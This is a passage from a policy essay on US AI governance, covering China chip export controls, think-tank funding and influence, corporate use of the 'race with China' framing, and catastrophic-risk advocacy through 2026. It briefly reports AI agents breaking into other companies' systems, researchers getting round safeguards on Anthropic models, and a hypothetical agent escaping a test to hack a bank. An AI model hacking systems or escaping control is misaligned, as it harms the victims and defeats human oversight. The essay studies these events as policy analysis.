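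The other reasons were the shortage of chips, their likely use by the Chinese military and the damage to the credibility of export controls. If chips became plentiful, the argument about scarcity would disappear, but the signatories could still reach the same conclusion from the other reasons. Having several reasons for a policy is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell whether any single finding would change their minds.

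### Changing a view

DeepSeek's R1 tested how analysts respond to bad news. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* acknowledged that the model had prompted a reassessment of assumptions about AI competition. In testimony to a House committee, Allen saw some merit in the claim that controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry, but rejected the claim that good AI no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips.

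Helen Toner of CSET did not change her position on the controls. Nine days after R1 came out, she told Fortune (2025) that revoking them would be a "huge victory" for China. This was not necessarily stubborn. R1 provided little evidence about the tighter controls the government introduced in October 2023, so an analyst who changed sides over it might have been responding to the headlines.

The largest change of view came earlier. In 2020 one of Khan's central recommendations was to protect certain civilian chip sales, but by 2022 he was working on a rule that ended them. However, the officials' superiors also wanted a tougher policy by then, and some of the evidence against such sales dated from before 2020.

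The changes over the H20 and in 2022 both led to stricter controls. Allen's concession after R1 was in the other direction, but he continued to support the policy. Sabatier would expect this from a coalition, whose members revise their methods but keep their goal. A clearer sign of an epistemic community would be a group of analysts who had supported a control and then asked the government to drop it because it had not worked. The Brookings commentary comes close when it argues that controls may have made more sense in the past, but one commentary does not show that a group has changed its mind.

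### Whether the criteria are too strict

Strategists might object that Haas's criteria suit natural science, where people can repeat an experiment, whereas nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without chip controls. Haas anticipated part of this objection when he wrote that members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists or use their methods. Other contributors to the same journal issue studied economists and banking regulators. Cross thinks later researchers mistakenly narrowed the concept to scientists.

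Adler's case answers this better, because the arms controllers could not test their theory either. The superpowers had never fought a nuclear war, and Adler argues that leaders' expectations of one came partly from the experts' models. The arms controllers needed a common way to judge arguments, such as asking whether a weapon would make a first strike more attractive. The AI analysts have no equivalent question that both sides of the debate over chip sales accept as decisive.

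The objection is stronger against Haas's idea that experts withdraw when the evidence contradicts them. Scientists rarely abandon a theory after one contrary result, and officials would get little help from advisers who fell silent whenever they were unsure. A fairer test would be whether analysts change their advice at all in response to such evidence, and Allen and Khan would both pass it.

If the tests of validity were dropped altogether, almost any lobby would qualify as an epistemic community. The Semiconductor Industry Association has recognised experts, a shared belief in American leadership, a theory that export controls help Chinese competitors and a clear policy aim. It would qualify even if it dismissed every study that contradicted its views.

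Cross loosens the criteria more usefully by treating cohesion as a matter of degree. She suggests that more cohesive communities are more likely to influence policy. The chip controls fit this pattern, since a small group with similar views got much of what it wanted in 2022 and a larger, looser one failed to stop the H20 sales in 2025. But the small group worked inside the government, which may explain its success better than its cohesion does.

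### One community, several or none

National security analysts as a whole are not an epistemic community. They have expertise and similar values, but they disagree about causes and have no agreed way to judge policies. Their shared aim is too broad to settle many policy questions.

Dunlop describes how separate epistemic communities in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence on growth hormones differently, and how governments used these groups to justify their own policies. The supporters of denial could be one such community, but their critics have too little in common to be another. Wessner wants targeted controls and more investment, Brookings is open to selling better chips, and Chan's main concern is that Washington is watching too few contests.

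The analysts who support denying China advanced chips do form an epistemic community, but since 2023 they have looked more like an advocacy coalition. They work with members of Congress, former officials and campaigners, and they have kept the same goal while changing their arguments with each new chip.

The best candidate for an epistemic community is the small group around CSET and NSCAI from about 2019 to 2022, including Buchanan, Khan, Chhabra and Matheny. Several of its members argued that computing power drives progress in AI and that a few countries control the supply of chips. Outsiders could check the first claim against published research on AI training and the second against market shares. The group also had a specific project of controlling chipmaking equipment together with allies. The group only partly meets the validity criterion, because its members had a test for whether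 computing power mattered but none for whether denying it to China would work.

Haas expected that when experts split into factions over ambiguous evidence, politicians would tend to settle the question on political grounds. In 2025 the analysts were divided over H20 sales to China, and Trump allowed the sales during a trade truce over rare earths.

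## Whether the analysts serve state and corporate interests

When Trump allowed the H20 sales, he ignored many of the analysts who study China. This counts against critics' view that these analysts tell powerful people what they want to hear. But the critics often combine four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
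| Funders choose the conclusions | Analysts change a finding when a donor objects, or when their donors change | Analysts reach conclusions that cost their donors money |
| Careers reward agreement with officials | Analysts who dissent miss out on jobs that similar colleagues get | Dissenters do as well as their colleagues |
| Officials use reports to justify decisions they have already made | Officials order or cite a report after deciding, and ignore contrary ones | Officials change a plan because of a report |
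| Companies borrow the framing for their own ends | Companies cite China in support of policies they wanted anyway | Companies accept losses that their own argument about China requires |

### Who pays the institutes

One foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded CSET's launch in January 2019 with $55 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' grant record *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs the foundation, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. It later added $38.92 million over three years, and CSET put the total at more than $100 million. The foundation filed the later grant under potential risks from advanced AI, so its stated motive was not rivalry with China.

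CSET's donors have since changed. For 2025, CSET (2026) lists two gifts of $1 million or more, from an individual named Craig Falls and from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $999,999, the defence contractor Leidos between $15,000 and $99,999, and Nvidia less than $15,000. Open Philanthropy is not on the list, though CSET may still have been spending earlier grants from it.

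SCSP, which Eric Schmidt chairs, is part of his family's private foundation, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. SCSP also funds other institutes, and gave ASPI a grant for its Critical Technology Tracker, published in March 2023.

Most of RAND's revenue comes from government work. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* show revenue of $555.7 million for the year to September 2025, of which $426.2 million came from contracts and grants. Federal agencies supplied 92% of its American contract and grant revenue. Much of that work is unrelated to war. RAND's *How We're Funded*, which gives a lower revenue total of $469.7 million, lists $82.1 million from the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies, and $72.6 million from the health department and related agencies. Charitable contributions to RAND almost tripled in a year, from $32.7 million to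 $96.7 million.

CNAS and CSIS take more money from companies. Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* found that large defence contractors gave CNAS at least $6.6 million and CSIS at least $4.1 million between 2019 and 2023. CNAS received another $1.42 million from them in 2024, according to Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants a less military foreign policy, counts only about 110 defence companies, so its figures leave out most of the money from technology companies. CSIS's *Corporations*, an undated donor list, includes many of those:

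| Contribution to CSIS | Some of the companies and trade groups |
|---|---|
| $250,000 or more | Amazon, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Qualcomm, RTX |
| $100,000–$249,999 | ASML, Google, Microsoft |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Meta, Nvidia, Semiconductor Industry Association |

Corporate donors to CNAS get two private briefings a year with its experts for $35,000, four for $65,000 and six for $125,000 or more. Donors at the top level can also nominate an executive to its board of advisors.

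Outsiders can examine these donors, but about 40% of the 75 leading foreign policy think tanks that the Quincy Institute tracks, including FDD and AEI, disclose none of theirs. The public knows about Lockheed Martin's and Northrop Grumman's support because a moderator at an AEI event once thanked them for it.

### Whether funders choose the conclusions

The clearest case of a funder ordering a report comes from outside AI. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement between governments that had stopped the Emirates from importing armed drones. According to the Quincy Institute, Michèle Flournoy, then head of CNAS, sent the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked "whether this is what you had in mind". The ambassador later wrote that the study would help push the debate in the right direction. The Emirates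 chose the question and liked the findings, but these emails do not show that CNAS would have reached different conclusions for another funder.

The same ambassador commented on a draft Atlantic Council report about Iran. Its author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept her main argument. This kind of influence is probably more typical, and it is hard to detect without leaked emails.

Critics more often point to recommendations that would benefit a donor. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that CNAS published a paper calling for tens of billions of dollars' worth of extra B-21 bombers while their maker, Northrop Grumman, was one of its largest donors. The Intercept (2021) found that CNAS had received at least $1.1 million from the Pentagon and had also urged Congress to spend more on advanced battlefield technology. A CNAS spokesperson said that the institute was completely independent,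 but did not say which projects the Pentagon had paid for. Long-range bombers would also clearly be useful in a Pacific war, so a better test of donor influence is whether analysts without Northrop Grumman's money recommended them too.

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas looked for funders' influence by interviewing dozens of current and former think-tank staff and grant managers. One grant manager told them that a recipient knows it might lose its funding "if they're very disloyal". A former analyst called the work "a kind of propaganda". The interviews are good evidence that some analysts censor themselves, but they concerned nuclear weapons rather than AI. In that field, according to the study, all 45 think tanks in the sample took money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping the weapons.

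AI chips are different because donors disagree about them. Nvidia, Qualcomm, ASML and the Semiconductor Industry Association all have reasons to want sales to China, and all gave money to CSIS, where Gregory Allen has defended the export controls. The technology think tank ITIF includes both Nvidia and Anthropic in its donor list, *Our Supporters*, but the two companies disagree about chip sales, so no analyst could please both on that issue.

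CSET's work has sometimes conflicted with the interests of its corporate donors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article (Abiri, 2025), reports that in March 2025 Google, the largest of them, asked the government to override state laws on the most advanced AI models. Later that year three CSET analysts argued in The Hill that a moratorium on state AI laws would hold back innovation and could endanger national security. CSET also says its research on Chinese military contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports, which ran against the interests of Nvidia, another donor. But Nvidia's gift was too small to have had much influence, so the Google example is stronger evidence of independence.

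Foundations also fund work with differing aims. A 2024 grant to CNAS covered both research on technological competition with China and unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts on military AI (Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* (2024)). Open Philanthropy funded CSET, where several designers of the chip controls had worked, and is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the previously described attack on the race story. However, in 2025 Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic, a company with a stake in the dispute.

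The evidence on chip controls is mostly against the claim that funders choose the analysts' conclusions. That evidence is weaker for military spending, because the defence companies all benefit from a larger budget and no comparable group of donors wants a smaller one. Schmidt both funds and runs SCSP, so it is unlikely to contradict him on anything he cares about.

Funders have much more influence over which questions analysts study than over what they conclude. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. Funders might pay for nine studies of how to stay ahead of China and one of whether China is racing at all. All ten could be honest, but an official who read them would still get the impression that experts had settled whether China is racing.

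### Whether careers reward agreement

People move easily between the institutes, government and AI companies. CNAS encourages its staff to advise presidential campaigns in their own time and calls itself an organisation of "futures, not formers" that has launched experts into government. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden years.

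Officials also move from government to research institutes. Alan Estevez, who oversaw the October 2022 rule at the Commerce Department, joined the new advisory board of CSET, which studies the rule's effects, in October 2025. He knows the rule unusually well, but he also has a reason to want it to look successful.

Under Trump, more of the senior appointees came from companies and investment firms. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jacob Helberg, who became an under secretary of state, had been an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

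These moves show that analysts have something to gain from pleasing officials, but not that they change their views to do so. An administration that wants tough controls will hire people who already support them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare what analysts wrote before and after they had a realistic chance of a government job, or follow the careers of equally qualified analysts who disagreed about China.

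The signatories of the letter against H20 sales publicly opposed a sitting president, but that does not by itself refute the claim, because an analyst who hopes for a government job can wait for the next president. Analysts could therefore benefit professionally from views that some future administration might hold, rather than from agreeing with the current one. They would then be free to argue about chips, but much less free to argue that American leadership in AI is unnecessary. Analysts' disagreements roughly fit this pattern, though they would also fit it if people who doubted the need for American leadership chose other work.

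Falling out with officials can hurt an institute. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to limit its ties with several research organisations, including CNAS, and to bar service members from some of their fellowships and graduate programmes starting that September (InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*). Hegseth said he wanted a "more rigorous and relevant education" for military leaders. He did not present the decision as a punishment for anyone's views on AI, but other institutes could reasonably take it as a warning.

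The claim about careers is plausible and fits how the institutes recruit, but it is unproven. Analysts have a stronger incentive to stay within the range of views that people in Washington take seriously than to agree with whoever is in power.

### Whether reports come after the decision

Some advice clearly came before the decision. Khan and Flynn published their proposals for controls on chipmaking equipment before Biden was elected, and his officials later changed the plan substantially. The officials might have chosen Khan and Flynn because they liked the conclusion, but they did not order it.

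Officials are more selective with advice they did not ask for. Congress adopted many of NSCAI's proposals for reorganising the Pentagon but largely ignored its spending targets, although both came from the same commissioners and rested on the same warning about China. If the warning had persuaded Congress, it should have met the spending targets too. It seems more likely that legislators adopted the proposals that cost little or that they already favoured.

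CSET's study of almost 3,000 Chinese defence contracts shows how a report can strengthen a position a politician already holds. CSET built a conference around the study in October 2025 and invited John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, to give the main speech. His committee had supported strict chip controls since at least the diffusion rule. The study gave him better evidence for them, but there is no sign that it changed his mind.

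That does not make the study wrong. Whether a private Chinese company won a military contract is a matter of record, no matter who cites it. A government that wants its policy to work also has a reason to prefer accurate reports. The danger is that politicians will cite only the reports that suit them.

The institutes' incentives make them easier to use in this way. CSET's *Funding Policy* says that questions from policymakers help set its research agenda. CSET also described its enlarged grant from Open Philanthropy as a vote of confidence in its work and its "policy outcomes". A funder that rewards outcomes gives analysts a reason to work on questions that officials are ready to act on, even if it never asks for a particular answer.

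Officials use reports selectively to support what they already want, but the reports did more than justify decisions in the case of the 2022 chip controls.

### How companies use the race

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His claim is hard to reconcile with CSET's and Chan's spending figures, though he may have been measuring something else.

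OpenAI used the same argument for a longer list of requests in the suggestions it sent the government for the AI Action Plan in March 2025, which mention China more than 30 times, according to Transformer. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It cited competition with China as a reason for measures that an AI company would want anyway: building data centres faster, buying more AI for government, loosening copyright limits on training data and shielding companies from differing state laws.

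In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose it and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* acknowledges that opponents also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments, so the China argument may not have decided the matter. The same article reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Some of the group's advertisements called such regulation "pro-China legislation".

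Companies also cite the race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States will win by denying China chips, while Nvidia says the country will win by selling its technology to the world. Nvidia earns money from the sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need the chips. Their executives may believe what they say, but each position matches the company's business so closely that the company's support gives officials little evidence that the position is right.

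The claim that companies borrow the framing is the best supported of the four. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, goes further, arguing that industry and national security figures have together turned AI companies into "strategic national assets", which makes it harder to regulate them and easier to give them public money. It gives examples from competition law, privacy and industrial policy. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper describing four competition bills as threats to national security.

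AI Now also shows that the companies' picture of China was misleading. While the companies warned that new rules would help unregulated Chinese rivals, Beijing was enforcing competition law against Alibaba and Tencent and writing its own data protection laws.

AI Now's critique is less convincing when it treats the security analysts as part of the same project. It points out that NSCAI and SCSP shared leadership, which is good evidence about those two bodies but not about the whole field. The idea that AI is a strategic asset also helped to justify the chip controls, which have cost companies such as Nvidia a great deal. Most of AI Now's examples date from before those controls.

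The race framing does not by itself justify deregulation, the conclusion companies usually draw from it. Abiri points out that deregulation helps a country win only if rules slow its companies down, the lead it gains lasts, and the benefits of extra speed outweigh the dangers. Someone can believe in the contest with China and reject all three assumptions. Helen Toner, now CSET's interim executive director, has said that groundless anxiety about China should not determine American AI regulation.

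Some security experts have supported the companies, however. In September 2021, twelve former defence and intelligence officials signed a letter warning that the competition bills would hurt the United States in its technology race with China. According to AI Now, Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

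## Competition with catastrophic-risk experts for government attention

Security analysts and technology companies both warn officials about China. Catastrophic-risk experts want to warn the same officials that AI could cause mass harm whichever country builds it. Both warnings can be true, but the more time officials spend on one, the less they have for the other.

### Why attention is scarce

Few senior American officials handle AI. In 2026 much of the work fell to Scott Bessent, on top of his regular duties as treasury secretary. In June the head of Amazon warned him about two Anthropic models. In November he or his department was involved in the Megaspeed blacklisting, the remote access rule and the understanding with China on military AI.

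Congress has few openings too. Most stand-alone bills never get a vote, but Congress passes a defence act every year, so the sponsors of the three chip bills want to attach them to it. In a 1984 book on how issues reach the American government, the political scientist John Kingdon called such openings policy windows. A proposal gets through when officials are worried about a problem, someone already has a remedy and the politics allow it, but the window may soon close.

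Events often decide which problem officials worry about. Three weeks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model that supported the case for moving faster. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own AI agents had broken into other companies' systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). These reports helped the people who had warned about losing control of AI.

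The displacement of one framing by another is most visible at hearings, because only a few witnesses can testify. Leach (2026) recalls in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, his worst fear was that AI companies would "cause significant harm to the world". He returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing on AI competition. According to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*, the chairman, Ted Cruz, cited China's aim of leading the world by 2030. All four witnesses were technology executives, and all four asked for simpler policy on AI projects. The race framing had displaced the safety framing, although no security analysts testified.

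### What each group brings

| Asset | Security analysts | Catastrophic-risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Many have held government jobs or hope to | Often through AI companies, hearings and open letters |
| Private information | Some hold clearances and receive classified briefings | Some work at AI companies and see unreleased models |
| Familiar category | Rivalry between great powers | No close precedent |
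| Scientific standing | Knowledge of China, weapons and supply chains | Support from some of the best-known computer scientists |
| Ready-made remedy | Export controls under existing law | Pauses, bans and compulsory tests, which mostly need new laws |

The security analysts' biggest advantage may be that policymakers already know their subject. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races, one with China for an economic and military edge and another towards superintelligence. Beall (2025) described the second as "humanity against time and our own creation". He thought it got less attention because it was unprecedented, whereas everyone in Washington understood competition between great powers.

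Risk experts' scientific standing gets them invited to testify but isn't enough to get their proposals adopted. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists, signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and both testified to a Senate subcommittee that summer. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

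No agency existed to enforce a pause on AI development, and there was no agreed test for ending one. The Commerce Department, however, already issued export licences, so a president worried about Chinese chips could act without asking Congress.

### From safety to the race

Risk experts still drew considerable government attention in 2023 and 2024. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes Biden's safety order of October 2023 and the first global AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted that November. Sixteen companies made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, though by then the hosts had added innovation to the agenda. Biden's order used emergency powers under the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to make companies report on powerful new models and share their safety tests. Within weeks, an opponent warned at a U.S. House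 hearing on the order that suppressing innovation at home would not stop China.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. On 11 February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, which 60 countries signed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

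The change was smaller than the new names suggest, since both institutes kept testing models for dangerous abilities. But the names show which word ministers thought would win support. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and mentions the race again in its opening line. In a foreword that the blogger Chiang reproduces, Trump calls technological dominance "a national security imperative". But the plan also includes research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and a Republican congressman later cited that part of the plan when he asked for more such research.

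In 2025, companies that wanted fewer rules and more exports had more success than either security analysts or catastrophic-risk experts. Trump dropped the diffusion rule and allowed H20 sales to China. He had accepted the analysts' view that the United States was in a race with China, but he rejected many of the policies that they and the risk experts proposed.

### Mythos and the June shutdown

The administration took the same line at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke about rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

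In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the model and found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them in practice.

The company, not the government, made that decision, and it suited both framings. A risk expert could call Mythos a dangerous ability that nobody had prepared for, while a security analyst could call it a weapon that America had and China lacked. The same month, a congressional roundtable on American power discussed the possibility that the race was "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* from Rep. Min's office. Robert Atkinson of ITIF replied that he didn't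 think AI would kill anyone present.

Officials who had played down safety testing soon began arranging it. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that CAISI had agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that the White House was drafting an order on vetting AI. An order followed on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a policy for innovation and cybersecurity, and praises Trump for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

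The government would review frontier models under a voluntary framework, which it kept confidential. In September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it. Risk experts had gained a form of testing, but outsiders could not judge how strict it was.

Ten days after the order, the government imposed a licence requirement that led Anthropic to withdraw two of the best American models. Martijn Rasser, who had helped explain the 2022 chip controls, reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that Amazon's security researchers had apparently found a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, a former NSCAI commissioner, told Bessent. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, informed Anthropic that it needed a licence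 to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down worldwide. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 30 June.

Risk experts had long worried that someone would get past a model's safeguards and use it to cause harm. But the remedy came from export law, which treats foreigners and Americans differently. An American criminal who knew how to defeat the safeguards would be just as dangerous as a foreign one. It is also unclear whether the law applies, since software on an American server does not leave the country when a foreigner sends it a question. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

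Perhaps neither framing explains the shutdown. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and some people would call the June order retaliation. Whatever the motive, Rasser, a security analyst, wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of AI models and has legal powers to match, because officials now have few choices between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Many risk experts had wanted a similar regulator.

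### September 2026

September was the risk experts' best month since 2023. On the 3rd, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and one of the company's senior safety researchers estimated a 10% chance that AI would "kill all humans" within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman scaled back development at OpenAI.

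The hacking incidents made these warnings harder to dismiss. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) found that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals as they grew more worried that developers would lose control of their models. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

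China remained part of the argument. Common Dreams quotes a warning that blamed the danger partly on companies' "belief that they are in a race" with less responsible developers. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei himself warned of a national security risk if Chinese companies eventually pulled ahead. Altman said competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need to slow development.

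Even so, Trump and Xi put the dangers of AI on their agenda. They had agreed in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported on 14 September that fear of catastrophe had moved AI to the top of the agenda for their next meeting. In Washington later that month, Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

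ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, and the summit as a whole produced no major breakthrough.

A channel between Washington and Beijing could still be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Beijing would have to decide whether this was an accident or an attack, and an early call from Washington might prevent retaliation. The call would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack could make the same call. A channel also fits both framings, because risk experts want governments to share news of accidents and security officials have used hotlines since the Cold War.

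Three days after the two governments published their statements, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

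1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The first layer covers much of what risk experts worry about, and none of the four is about China. But the companies would police themselves, and the agreement created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology.

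The Accord is a clear sign that risk experts had changed what the White House talked about, but much weaker evidence that they had changed what companies were required to do.

### Who gets a hearing

Stanford HAI's counts of witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings, sorted by employer and subject, offer a rough check on these episodes. The number of witnesses rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was 102 in 2025.

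| Witnesses' sector | 2017–18 | 2025 | Approximate number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% | 38 |
| Government | 35% | 10% | 10 |
| Academia | 26% | 15% | 15 |
| Other, including nonprofits | 26% | 38% | 39 |

Industry gained the most. Stanford HAI calls it the largest group, although the "other" category is slightly larger. Neither national security analysts nor catastrophic-risk experts have their own category. An analyst from CNAS and someone from a charity that warns about extinction would presumably both count as "other", while a CSET researcher might count as an academic.

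When witnesses are counted by subject, national security and defence drew 74 between 2017 and 2025, second only to general AI governance with 113. In the House, security accounted for 49 of 283 witnesses, or 17%. Catastrophic risk had no category of its own, so witnesses who warned about it could be counted under any of several subjects. The figures show that security was an established subject for hearings, although most witnesses testified about other subjects.

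Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements into themes and found three common beliefs: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are advancing American values. She calls the third "AI nationalism". Most of her examples come from executives and senators, which suggests that companies did at least as much as security analysts to bring the contest with China into these hearings. Her method identifies themes but doesn't measure how often they came up. She also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

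*What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for every Congress member's public statements on AI and another to score them from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how far concern about China drove the member's views. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members. Most of the others had China in mind when they talked about AI, and the most conservative members were the most likely to focus on it alone. Only about 20 took AGI seriously. Of the 21 members named in the study, seven cared only or mainly about beating China, and most of the rest had at least some concern about safety.

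The author spot-checked the scores and thought them reasonable but noisy. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the survey probably misses any change in politicians' views after the incidents of 2026. The survey also measures what politicians say in public, and a senator who worries about extinction may find it easier to talk about China.

Policy documents, like politicians, are hard to classify. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used two AI models to label policy texts. Their labels differed mainly on whether a text belonged under "national security" or "safety and security". Cybersecurity fitted both, since "national security" covered threats from foreign states and "safety and security" covered testing and incident reports. A count of official documents could therefore make either framing look dominant, depending on which category included cybersecurity.

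### When both agendas advanced together

Safety measures did not stall in late 2026 during the weeks when Washington was tightening chip controls, which suggests that attention to one framing does not always come at the other's expense.

| Date | Measures against China | Measures on the dangers of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Commerce announces the remote access rule | – |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |
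| 23 November | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed and six others | – |
| 3 December | The Senate Banking chairman backs three chip bills | The White House announces deadlines under the Accord |

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached their understanding about people's role in military AI. Trump also said that they wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

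Both could go ahead partly because different people did most of the work. Commerce lawyers can draft a licensing rule while diplomats prepare a summit, and under the Accord the companies supply their own safety teams. A summit may even increase the attention AI gets, because a president's staff have to find something to say about it. Bessent's involvement in many of these decisions suggests that an official who takes up one side of the subject often ends up handling the other.

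But the guardrails required little of the government. The chip rule has numerical limits and a licensing system, whereas neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. These weeks show that light safety measures can advance alongside strict chip controls. October 2023 is better evidence that demanding measures can too, because that month the Biden administration both tightened the chip rules and issued the safety order, which included compulsory reporting.

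Both groups gained influence in 2023, lost it in 2025 and regained it in late 2026, which is hard to explain if they were mainly taking attention from each other. A better explanation may be the president's willingness to impose costs on technology companies. Biden was willing in 2023 and Trump mostly was not in 2025, but by late 2026 the hacking incidents and the Nvidia scandal had made it harder for the companies to resist. Three episodes cannot prove this, and Trump asked much less of the AI developers than of the chip exporters.

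The two framings do conflict over speed. A government can restrict China's access to chips while auditing American models, but it cannot tell its own companies to both speed up and stop AI development. Neither the chip rule nor the Accord requires American companies to develop AI more slowly.

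## Catastrophic risk restated as a national security problem

A general warning about AI is unlikely to persuade officials who fear falling behind China to slow American companies down. Some catastrophic-risk experts therefore describe an AI catastrophe as a threat to national security, a subject officials already take seriously. Some security analysts have begun to do the same.

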